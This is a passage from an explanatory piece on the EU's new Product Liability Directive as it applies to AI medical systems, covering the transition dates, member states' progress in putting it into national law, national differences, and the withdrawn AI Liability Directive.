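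The company could not reduce what it owes the man by blaming the doctor, though national law might let it recover some of the money from her or the hospital. A hospital may also count as a manufacturer if it builds its own system or substantially modifies one it bought.

The new rules cover only products that go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. If the hospital's system went on sale in 2025, the 1985 rules still apply, unless an update changes the system so much that the law treats it as a new product.

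Many countries will miss the deadline. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the law, which applies from 9 December and covers AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). An EU directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so patients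 in countries that miss the deadline may have to wait for the new rights.

National laws will also differ after countries adopt the rules. Reed Smith notes that Finland does not let companies use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording on how hard a claim must be for a patient to prove before the presumption applies.

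The directive does not cover claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). For now, the man can seek compensation from his doctor or the hospital only under his own country's malpractice law, which will usually require him to prove fault.
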